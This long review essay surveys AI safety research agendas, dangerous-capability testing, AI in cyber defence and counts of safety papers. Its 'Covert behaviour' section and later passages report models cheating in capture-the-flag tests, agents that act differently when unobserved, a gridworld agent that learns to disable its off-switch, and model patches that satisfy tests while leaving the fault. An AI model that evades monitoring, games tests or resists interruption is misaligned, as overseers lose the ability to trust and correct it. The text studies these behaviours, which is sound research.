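Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some of the emergent abilities claimed for language models appear to be mirages, but they did not rule out that models can have such abilities. They couldn't query several of the models, including PaLM, so they relied on published scores for those.

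### Replies to the objection

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of the objection in 2022. They accepted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress, but pointed out that jumps also occur in classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. Multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, however, which weakens their point.

A stronger reply is that some jumps remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models saved at different points in training on two large sets of exam questions. It measured progress by pretraining loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Once the loss fell below a certain threshold, accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all improved abruptly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the resulting definition, that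 an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. It concludes that whether a jump is real depends on the task and on how the model learns.

Grokking is also hard to attribute to the choice of metric. Each answer in that experiment was a single symbol, so the multiplication of probabilities in the table can't have produced the jump. The network's loss on unseen equations, a continuous measure, also began its final fall very late. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports discontinuities in continuous measurements of the internals of small models. However, these results come from small networks, and grokking is a change over training time rather than with model size.

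Averaging over training runs may hide some jumps in ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes cases where runs that differ only in their random starting point split into two groups, one with a given ability and one without it. The average over many runs can then rise gradually with model size even though individual models change abruptly.

A smoother scoring rule is not always better. If the right sum is 1,235 and a model answers 9,235, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 8,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds across different scoring rules, test questions and prompts, and if researchers can identify a mechanism. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

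The case for testing models does not depend on sharp jumps in their underlying skill, because many dangerous tasks are all-or-nothing. If a cyberattack has five steps and fails when any one of them fails, an attacker whose model improves from a 50% to a 90% success rate per step goes from succeeding 3% of the time to 59%. Exact match is therefore the right scoring rule for someone defending a network. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* went too far when it presented the 2023 result as a reason to perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable models.

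Gradual progress can also go unnoticed. The "Unreal Engine" trick would have surprised OpenAI just as much if CLIP's ability had grown slowly with size, because nobody was measuring it. The objection does matter for early warning, because developers who know which ability to watch and choose a fine-grained measure may see it developing in smaller models.

### Finding and removing abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted large research groups to scan their models for many possible abilities, including ones no model had yet shown. They proposed a test set that would keep growing, with tasks such as running a user's malicious code, producing illegal content, and writing convincing but false text on any topic. A fixed test set would cover only the dangers that people had thought of when they wrote it.

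Prompts can also fail to reveal an ability, as they did for months with CLIP. The paper therefore suggests trying to predict what a model can do from its weights alone. It also suggests looking for new kinds of failure, which might be signs of a function nobody intended.

Failing to find emergent capabilities in a model is reassuring only if the search would have detected them had they been present. Researchers could test a detector by planting functions for it to find, as with backdoors, but a detector that finds planted functions might still miss capabilities that emerge on their own.

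Once developers find a dangerous ability, they can try to prevent the next model from acquiring it or train the existing model to forget it. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that it may be hard to tell whether an ability is gone or only hidden or partly removed. For example, a model that no longer explains in English how to make a poison might still do so in another language. Developers could check by briefly retraining the model on the forbidden task. If the ability returns much faster than a model without it could learn it, the removal was superficial.

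### Covert behaviour

All these tests rely on a model behaving the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Hendrycks and colleagues gave two precedents for doubting this. In an experiment by Charles Ofria, digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and evolve, came to detect when he was monitoring them, "played dead" while he did, and behaved differently afterwards. Volkswagen made cars that got around emissions monitors.

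Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, who intended to cheat, the digital organisms had no intentions. Evolution favoured those that passed the monitor. The paper argues that training for human approval could have the same effect on an advanced agent, and that an agent that plans well could be skilled at hiding its deception. If this conjecture about future systems is right, the tests become least reliable for the most capable models, where missing a danger matters most.

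### Routine testing for dangerous capabilities

Tests much like those Hendrycks and colleagues proposed are now a normal part of releasing a leading model. The AI Security Institute has tracked the cyber capabilities of AI models since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots, then used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a hidden string, and then built simulations of multi-step attacks. It later caught models cheating in the capture-the-flag challenges. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. In April 2026 the institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers gave it access and told it to attack.

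The institute soon updated that result. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported in May that a newer version of the same model had completed one simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, but even three successes matter for a task this dangerous.

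Developers publish their own results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in the Mythos Preview card, says the model solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag problems. A perfect score can't show how much more a model could do, so the test set has to keep growing. Perfect scores also make models hard to compare. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

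It is unclear whether these skills were emergent. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. If so, they would resemble GPT-3's arithmetic, except that they are dangerous. The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests instead, as a guess, that the skills came more from targeted reinforcement learning than from greater scale or a research breakthrough. The answer matters little for testing, because developers need to know about a dangerous skill however it arose.

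In this case the tests affected the release. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before such models became widely available. Anthropic did not try to remove the ability, which would have made the model useless for that work. For future models on general release, it planned to block prohibited requests and most "high-risk dual use" ones, such as requests to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). Finding flaws is also dual use, but it is often benign.

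The 2021 argument was about what happens when developers deploy a model, but by 2026 a developer's own use of a model had also become a risk to assess. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered whether Mythos Preview, which it used heavily for coding and data generation, might tamper with the company's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic did not believe that the model had dangerous, coherent goals. This judgement about what the model is inclined to do is harder to test than whether it can break into a network, because the model might behave covertly.

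### Forecasting abilities from scale

Developers can predict pretraining loss very well. Wei and colleagues note that the relationship between loss and scale has held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Predicting a particular ability is much harder. A developer who knows the loss at which an ability appears could estimate when the next model will reach that loss, but finding it usually requires a model that already has the ability.

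Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a partial way to predict when abilities will emerge. They took small models that performed at chance on a task and trained them further on examples of it, which made the ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. By varying the number of examples, they fitted a curve to estimate when a model would show the ability with prompting alone. They tested the method on four standard benchmarks, including school mathematics problems and exam questions. In some cases it accurately predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability.

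The method's range, a fourfold increase in computation, is short. By Wei and colleagues' figures, OpenAI used about 13 times as much computation to train the largest GPT-3 model as the next largest, so the method could not have reliably predicted most of the arithmetic ability, which appeared between those two models. Researchers must also name the ability in advance and collect examples of it. To predict a dangerous ability, they would have to train a small model to perform it. The method cannot predict an ability that nobody has thought of, like CLIP's response to "unreal engine".

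## Systemic safety

Systemic safety, the fourth area of the 2021 list, uses ML to make the settings in which ML systems operate safer. A model that does well on every test of robustness, honesty and alignment can still do harm because of what happens around it. Hendrycks and colleagues reasoned that ML systems are more likely to fail or be misdirected in an insecure or turbulent setting. They proposed work on two hazards, cyberattacks and poor decisions by institutions, and said that these were not the only ones. For example, researchers might also build tools that help regulators audit the AI industry.

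The name "systemic safety", which replaced "external safety", resembles the financial term "systemic risk", the danger that one failure, such as the collapse of a bank, will spread through the whole system. The 2021 paper discusses a financial disaster, the Flash Crash, but under robustness rather than systemic safety. Systemic safety also differs from AI policy, which deals with laws, standards and treaties. Hendrycks and colleagues called policy work integral to safe deployment, but they expected most of their readers to be technical researchers and proposed tools that those researchers could build and test.

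Systemic safety differs from making a single model safe. A hospital's diagnostic model may be accurate, well calibrated and hard to fool, but an intruder with a stolen administrator password could still edit its reports, and no further work on the model would prevent that. If the intruder instead altered a scan so that the model misread it, the weakness would be in the model, and the relevant field would be adversarial robustness.

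"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) covered only accidents, which it attributed to poor design. It therefore left out harm that occurs when a system is well designed and its model works as intended, such as when an attacker uses a stolen password to break into a hospital's system or a general misreads a model's accurate warning.

### Insecure software around a safe model

Models run on computers alongside ordinary software, so an attacker who finds a bug in that software may gain control of an autonomous machine without attacking its model. Hendrycks and colleagues expected some systems to be unsuitable for release, but attackers can steal models that are kept private unless the developer's computers are secure. In a later post, Hendrycks and a co-author wrote that the spread of powerful models might be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons. But they gave cyber defence only two points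 out of three for importance, because reckless groups might develop such models themselves.

Hendrycks and colleagues also worried that ML would favour attackers. Hacking took specialised skills in 2021, and a model fine-tuned for it might make those skills unnecessary. Defenders can seldom make an attack impossible, so they try to make it cost more than it is worth. Suppose an attack takes $10,000 of an expert's time and has a 1% chance of bringing in $100,000. The average return is $1,000, so the attack loses money on average. If a model does the same work for $100, each attempt earns an average profit of $900, and the attacker can afford to try thousands of targets.

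They called the severity of this risk speculative, but they saw very little research on deep learning for cybersecurity. Hendrycks and his co-author later gave cyber defence the top score for both neglectedness and tractability. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues suggested using ML to:

- detect intruders, impersonators and disguised malicious programs
- learn how a program normally behaves and raise an alarm if it sends data when it should not
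- predict the next phase of an attack early enough to be useful
- find flaws in code and write the patches that fix them

Research on defence can also help attackers, so Hendrycks and colleagues asked researchers to choose techniques that are clearly defensive. Hendrycks and his co-author later wrote that they wanted detectors, for example, rather than automated penetration testers, which are programs that look for ways into a system. They also listed the criticism that the area would do good only if funders strongly discouraged work on attack capabilities. Finding flaws in code, an item on the 2021 list, may not be clearly defensive, because an attacker can use the results as well as the program's owner can.

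### AI in cyber defence by 2026

Models are now very good at finding security flaws in software. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities fixed in 2025. Anthropic later reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

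The Firefox project also gave some support to the objection about attackers, because Claude wrote exploits in a few cases. Anthropic described them as crude, and they worked only in a test environment that lacked some of a modern browser's protections. But real attackers were already using such models. The trade publication SC Media reports that suspected Chinese state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code, a tool for programmers, in a campaign against about 30 organisations. The attackers used a general coding product, not the models fine-tuned for hacking that the 2021 paper described. Anthropic expects its safeguards against such use to hinder some legitimate research and defensive work.

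The software flaws that AI finds are often serious. In *Google*, an article about that company's analysis of vulnerability discovery, Kovacs (2026) reports that flaws found by AI were more likely than others to let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer (remote code execution). This may be partly because of where researchers choose to look.

Repairing flaws has proved harder. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six real vulnerabilities. A patch counted as successful only if it blocked every known exploit and did not wrongly change what the program did. Both models had low success rates. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying fault. The six cases were deliberately complex, so the models might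 do better on routine flaws. Still, the researchers concluded that highly automated patching was more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix known ones, and that skilled engineers needed to supervise it.

Even a good patch can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, reports that Google found an AI framework designed to analyse patches and write exploits from them. Because people install patches slowly, attackers who develop exploits faster find more computers still exposed. If 5% of the computers still at risk receive the patch each day, about 21% of all the computers initially at risk are still exposed after 30 days, compared with 95% after one day.

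This delay would remain even with better models. Gekker and colleagues point out that cost and a lack of organisational capacity can hold up the adoption of an existing fix. People also have to process what the models find. Anthropic works with outside security firms that sort through Claude's findings and help notify the maintainers of affected software, who then get time to issue a fix before the details become public (Anthropic, 2026).

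Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that software has no flaws of a certain kind, which would avoid the race between patches and exploits. The proof covers every possible input at once. Fuzzing, the usual way to look for such flaws, runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A program that reads only eight bytes has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer that tried a million of them every second would cover about two in a million in a year.

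In 2016 Amodei and colleagues praised researchers who had formally verified the US federal aircraft collision avoidance system. Such verification has usually taken experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of reusable code. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the 2021 list, worked on this project and the Firefox project.

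The researchers turned existing fuzz tests into precise statements to prove, and Claude wrote the proofs. A language model can do this even though it makes mistakes, because a small, separately verified program rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again (Kleppmann, *Prediction*, 2025). According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, and Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

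EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the no-crash guarantee. The guarantee covers 239 entry points, where the fuzz tests call a library, for inputs under 64 megabytes and in a mathematical model of one kind of computer. A proof also establishes only what somebody thought to state. For example, a login program that accepts every password could still be proven never to crash.

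Among the defensive uses so far, proofs come closest to what Hendrycks and colleagues wanted, since a proof that a flaw is absent gives an attacker nothing to exploit. Proofs also suit systemic safety because the software around a model is much easier to verify than the model itself. Amodei and colleagues noted that formal verification is often not feasible for modern ML systems.

### Forecasts for leaders

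Hendrycks and colleagues based their case for better decision-making on the Cold War, when misunderstandings and political turbulence brought the world close to catastrophe several times even though nuclear weapons were a dependable technology. They concluded that a reliable technology is not safe if the institutions in charge of it make bad decisions, and they expected similar crises as militaries adopted ML. Hendrycks and his co-author added that better forecasts might keep a developer from rushing out a system in the mistaken belief that a rival was ahead.

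The 2021 paper proposes two kinds of tool for political leaders and military command centres. A forecasting tool would estimate the probability of events over the next few months or years, such as an epidemic or a border clash. It could process more information than a person, work faster and avoid partisan bias. An advisory tool would identify considerations that leaders had overlooked, such as similar past situations, groups that a decision would affect or other options.

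The Cold War shows that institutions matter, but it is weaker evidence that these tools would help. A forecasting system given the same false information as a leader might well produce the same wrong forecast.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that accurate forecasts could make matters worse by encouraging people to take more risks. Suppose a leader believes that any ultimatum carries a 10% risk of war and issues only one. An accurate forecasting tool then helps the leader find situations in which the risk is only 2%, and the leader issues ten ultimatums. The total risk of war rises to about 18%, although every forecast was right. Hendrycks and his co-author also cited Taleb's argument that relying on forecasts gives people a false sense of security and leaves them more exposed to extreme events.

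Forecasts of extreme events are the hardest to test. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 60% chance of not happening in 50 years, so the historical record provides little evidence of who forecast it well. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested testing a system on pivotal past events, using only data from before they happened. This is difficult with a model trained on the internet, because its training data probably includes the outcomes of events such as the Cuban Missile Crisis.

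### AI and professional forecasters

Forecasting tournaments avoid that problem by asking about events that have not happened yet. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of the best AI bots with a team of professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average scores below. Zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

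| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots lagged well behind until mid-2025 and had almost caught up by the following spring. The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, so a gap at least that large would be very common between two equally good teams, though this doesn't prove that they are equal. Individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before. The choice of bots also matters a lot, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

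In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled people on its test, ForecastBench. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best forecasters on social and political questions. He now works with an AI forecasting company, so he has a stake in the subject. Even so, the change since the early 2020s is large. When Hendrycks and his co-author scored this problem, they described it as "fairly outside the capabilities of current models".

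Some of the first users have been traders rather than governments. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a typical system as a leading model with added software that guides it through a long research process. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Founders who lost money are less likely to report their results, so this is much weaker evidence than a tournament.

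None of these results shows that forecasts improve leaders' decisions, which was the goal of the 2021 proposal. Advisory tools are even harder to evaluate than forecasts, which can eventually be checked against events. There is no easy way to score a tool for raising a question no one else had considered.

### Accidents that tools would not have prevented

Better tools may also fail to address the main causes of real accidents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked for real cases that fitted three of the five categories from 2016.

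Two fatal car crashes served as examples of safe exploration, because carmakers collect data on public roads to improve their systems. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and US crash investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have taken over, but investigators found that he relied too much on the automation. Neither car crashed because it was experimenting, so these are loose examples of safe exploration in the 2016 sense, but in both cases people had a safety mechanism and did not use it effectively.

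As an example of side effects, Raji and Dobbe discuss the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations that led to a lawsuit over the exposure of customers' private records. The company stood to gain from better recommendations, while its customers bore the risk. The 2016 account of side effects assumes a well-meaning designer who has overlooked something, but Raji and Dobbe point out that a designer may know about a harm and accept it because it falls on other people. They also include harms from building a system, such as those to badly paid workers who label disturbing material.

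Their example of scalable oversight is IBM Watson's cancer adviser, on which the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws prevented access to patient records, so the system was trained on medical guidelines and journals instead. Its advice was often too general to be useful, and it could not adapt to new findings. For example, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines after a new drug gained approval on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. The project closed before any doctor was confident enough to use it on real patients.

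Raji and Dobbe conclude that the 2016 categories miss everyday engineering mistakes, such as poor integration and maintenance, and that they neglect people other than the designer. They also want researchers to derive safety problems from real cases instead of theory.

Systemic safety addresses this only partly. Hendrycks and colleagues agreed that a system's surroundings can make it dangerous, but neither of their two problems fits these cases well. No hacker caused any of them, and Uber's managers already had a way to monitor operators, so another source of information might have made little difference. The Netflix case is mainly about privacy, which the 2021 paper leaves to others. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest in their discussion of monitoring, where they warn that operators may defer to a model too readily, as the Tesla driver did.

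Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) broaden the criticism in *Unsafe at any AUC*, arguing that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, so safety depends on the whole arrangement of people, organisations and machines. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that cold could make a rubber seal fail, but the organisation did not act on the warning, so a better forecast might not have helped. Kroll and colleagues recommend changes to institutions, such as senior posts for safety staff and rewards for people who habitually look for problems.

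They also cite the 2021 paper as an example of the mistaken belief that AI is too new for traditional ideas about safety. This is only partly fair, because although Hendrycks and colleagues did expect the safety methods used for ordinary software not to carry over to ML, they borrowed freely from older safety engineering, including the "Swiss cheese" model. In this model, several imperfect layers of protection stop more hazards than any one of them could. Kroll and colleagues consider it outdated because it assumes failures are random. If three independent layers each miss 10% of hazards, only 0.1% get past all three. But if the same overworked managers run all three layers, the layers may fail together.

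Hendrycks and colleagues conceded that technical solutions to social problems have limits. Gekker and colleagues later gave institutions more weight when they ranked the most important tasks in AI security, drawing on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. They put a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems first, followed by sharing information about threats and incidents. Research on generating secure code, which is much closer to the 2021 proposals, came fifth.

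## Other research agendas and the published literature

Only eight people wrote the two papers, so their lists might reflect little more than their own interests. Other groups' agendas from the same years and three studies that counted safety papers provide a way to check.

### Agendas from 2015 and 2016

Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark published *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* in 2015. It covers economics, law and ethics as well as computer science, where it names four problems:

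- verification, or whether the designers built the system right
- validity, or whether they built the right system
- security against people who try to manipulate the system
- control, or whether people can still correct a system that turns out to be wrong

Reward hacking is a validity problem. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to pick up as much dirt as possible, so it dumps its dirt on the floor and picks it up again. Security is one of the subjects that Amodei and colleagues left to others in 2016 and Hendrycks and colleagues took up in 2021.

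*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), which lists eight problems, came out within weeks of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of very capable AI.

| MIRI problem | Aim | Nearest 2016 problem |
|---|---|---|
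| Inductive ambiguity identification | Notice when the training data leave the right answer open | Distributional shift |
| Robust human imitation | Copy how a person does a complex task | None |
| Informed oversight | Train a system to help its overseer judge its work | Scalable oversight |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Pursue goals about the world, not about sensor readings | Reward hacking |
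| Conservative concepts | Learn concepts that exclude very untypical examples | Distributional shift, in part |
| Impact measures | Discourage large unintended effects | Side effects |
| Mild optimization | Pursue a goal without pushing it to extremes | Reward hacking |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Remove reasons to resist being switched off, for example | None |

The two lists overlap considerably, even though MIRI was thinking about hypothetical future systems and Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that could already be studied experimentally. Only safe exploration has no clear counterpart in the MIRI list. An earlier MIRI agenda, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein in 2014, had already made specifying values one of its three main topics.

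### AI Safety Gridworlds

The field still lacked a general consensus on its problems, according to Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. They worked at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, and built small simulated worlds to make eight problems concrete. Four of the eight come from the 2016 list: side effects, reward hacking (which they called "reward gaming"), distributional shift and safe exploration. The other four are:

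- safe interruptibility, or designing agents that neither seek nor avoid being interrupted
- the absent supervisor, or making sure an agent behaves the same when nobody is watching
- self-modification, or behaving well in a world where the agent can change itself
- robustness to adversaries, or detecting and adapting to friendly and hostile intentions

In every environment in "AI Safety Gridworlds", the agent sees a reward, while a hidden "performance function" measures how well it does what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call a task a robustness problem if the reward and performance functions are identical and a specification problem if they differ. Amodei and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction between correct and incorrect objectives.

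In the off-switch world, the reward and performance functions can favour different routes. An agent has to pass through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends. It can prevent this by taking a longer route over a button. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, each step deducts 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Suppose the direct route takes 6 steps and the detour 12. The direct route then brings 44 points if the agent passes and −100 if it is interrupted, an average of −28. The detour always brings 38, so an agent that maximises reward learns to disable the interruption. The performance function counts only uninterrupted episodes, where the direct route scores 44 and the detour 38, so leaving the button alone scores higher.

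Leike and colleagues tested two standard RL agents, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did poorly on the hidden functions in the specification problems. This was unsurprising because neither agent had any mechanism for dealing with such problems.

In the absent-supervisor world of "AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017), a supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and a certain tile brings a punishment only in those episodes. The paper compared this to the diesel emissions scandal. Hendrycks and colleagues made the same comparison in 2021, when the worry about covert behaviour was at least four years old.

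"AI Safety Gridworlds" leaves out interpretability, formal verification, scalable oversight, reward learning and problems with several agents. Leike and colleagues explained that these were harder to express as gridworlds, not that they were unimportant. A paper may therefore omit a topic because of its format, so the omission of scalable oversight in 2021 does not necessarily mean that researchers considered it unimportant.

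### Agendas from 2018 to 2021

In 2018 DeepMind's safety team proposed a broader division into specification, robustness and assurance. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), a count of publications, adopted it for technical work. It summarizes specification as defining a system's purpose, robustness as withstanding perturbations, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling a system in operation. Assurance is the clearest forerunner of the monitoring category in the 2021 paper, although assurance also includes interpretability. The boundaries are loose, since interruptibility was a specification problem in the gridworlds but Juric and colleagues put it under assurance.

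The 2018 agenda on reward modelling, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, also came from DeepMind and again had Jan Leike as its first author. It proposed learning a reward function from people's feedback and named five obstacles:

- the amount of feedback needed
- feedback on situations unlike those the agent will meet
- reward hacking
- unacceptable outcomes, such as an accident during training
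- the gap between the learned reward and what the trained agent actually does

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling", a 2018 paper from DeepMind, lists five challenges: the amount of feedback, the distribution of feedback, reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes and the reward-result gap. The first four roughly match scalable oversight, distributional shift, reward hacking and safe exploration in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so most of that paper's list was still in use at another laboratory two years later.

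In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch, one of the four MIRI authors, and David Krueger described 29 research directions, grouped by how many people and how many AI systems they involve. Most safety research considered one person and one system, and Critch and Krueger wanted more attention to cases with several of each, such as companies whose systems interact. Neither of the two main papers has a heading for such cases.

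Two other documents appeared within about a month of the 2021 paper. In August 2021, a large group at Stanford published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. "Foundation model" is the group's term for a large pretrained model. The paper's section on safety and alignment discusses misspecified goals and the difficulty of predicting what larger models will be able to do. In October, Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, invited proposals for work on deep-learning systems in four areas: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI.

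Improving human feedback is largely the same problem as scalable oversight, so a major funder was offering money for work on scalable oversight a month after Hendrycks and colleagues had published a list without it. Their list also had no heading for interpretability, another of the four areas. Whatever the reason, the two omissions did not reflect a general loss of interest in these topics.

### When the additions first appeared

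The table lists the earliest related entry in these other agendas for each of the seven problems that first received a heading in 2021. Hidden Model Functionality has two rows because it combines backdoors with emergent capabilities.

| Heading added in 2021 | Earliest related entry | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Value Learning | Value specification, in the first MIRI agenda | 2014 |
| Adversarial Robustness | Security, in Russell and colleagues; "robustness to adversaries", in Leike and colleagues | 2015; 2017 |
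| ML for Cybersecurity | AI in cyberattack and defence, discussed by Russell and colleagues under security | 2015 |
| Informed Decision Making | AI-assisted deliberation, in Critch and Krueger | 2020 |
| Hidden Model Functionality: emergent capabilities | Unforeseen abilities, in the Stanford report's safety section | August 2021 |
| Hidden Model Functionality: backdoors | Data poisoning, in the Stanford report's security section | August 2021 |
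| Translating Values to Action | No close match | – |
| Value Clarification | No close match | – |

Some matches are looser than others. Critch and Krueger wanted AI to help people deliberate, which is a broader goal than providing forecasts for political leaders. Still, three of the seven additions had appeared in some form before June 2016, so they were not new to the field. Of the seven, Hidden Model Functionality seems most tied to the period when it was added.

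### Three ways to count safety papers

An agenda records what its authors want others to work on. Three studies searched the literature to find out what researchers published, but their definitions of safety differed widely.

| | Juric and colleagues | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | *Whose Safety?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1985–2019 | Up to November 2023 | 2020–2025 |
| Where they looked | Scopus, Web of Science, Google Scholar | Scopus, Web of Science, citations from 11 influential papers | Ten conferences |
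| How they chose papers | Keyword searches for 11 topics | Keyword search, then reading | Language models classified titles and abstracts |
| Papers on safety | Over 3,000 | 383 | 2,182 |
| Robustness of ordinary image classifiers | Included | Included | Excluded |
| Leading topic | Interpretability | Noise and outliers | Interpretability |

Juric and colleagues adjusted each search until about 90% of a sample of its results were relevant. This limits the number of irrelevant papers but does not measure how many relevant ones the search missed. They found that research had increased markedly since 2015, and that interpretability contributed most to the growth. Adversarial robustness and the smaller literature on value alignment and safe exploration were also growing strongly. Reward hacking and interruptibility received less attention.

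They did not search for side effects or scalable oversight, so two of the five problems from 2016 are missing from the count. The searches also returned many papers on general machine learning. The most common keywords include decision trees (1,017 papers), fuzzy systems (929) and genetic algorithms (738), and the journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*. Much of this literature probably had little to do with the concerns of Amodei and colleagues.

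Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) made a narrower selection in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", which produced 2,666 papers, and found another 117 by following citations. They kept about one in seven of these, after removing papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motivation or applied only to one narrow use.

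The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples or corrupted images. The second largest dealt with lack of monitoring, which in this study covers interpretability and some work on privacy, and the third with misspecified systems. Papers that discuss existential risk directly fall within the smallest of the eight groups. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than preventing extinction and continues older work on the safety of technology. Their evidence supports this for the literature they searched, but a search for "robust" is bound to find many papers on robustness. They also left out online forums, where much of the discussion of existential risk happens.

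Unsafe exploration, one of the dropped problems, ranked fifth in size among the eight groups, ahead of adversarial attacks. Researchers had evidently published a good deal on safe exploration by 2023.

*Whose Safety?* (November 2026) uses the strictest definition. It counts papers on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, but only if safety is at least as important to the paper as its other goals. Of 69,290 papers, 2,182 qualified. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when safety papers outnumbered AI ethics papers for the first time, 1,282 to 1,213.

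### The falling share of interpretability

The same study reports that interpretability fell from 56% to 33% of safety papers between 2020 and 2025, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. The numbers of papers, calculated from the yearly totals and shown in the table, give a different picture from the percentages.

| Group | 2020 | 2025 |
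|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 19 papers (55.9%) | About 417 papers (32.5%) |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 6 papers (18%) | About 770 papers (60%) |
| Agent foundations, or the theory of idealised agents | 6 papers (17.6%) | About 8 papers (0.6%) |
| All safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |

The number of interpretability papers grew about 22-fold, and their share of all papers accepted by the ten conferences rose from about 0.3% to 2.1%. Interpretability still became a smaller part of safety research because other safety topics grew faster.

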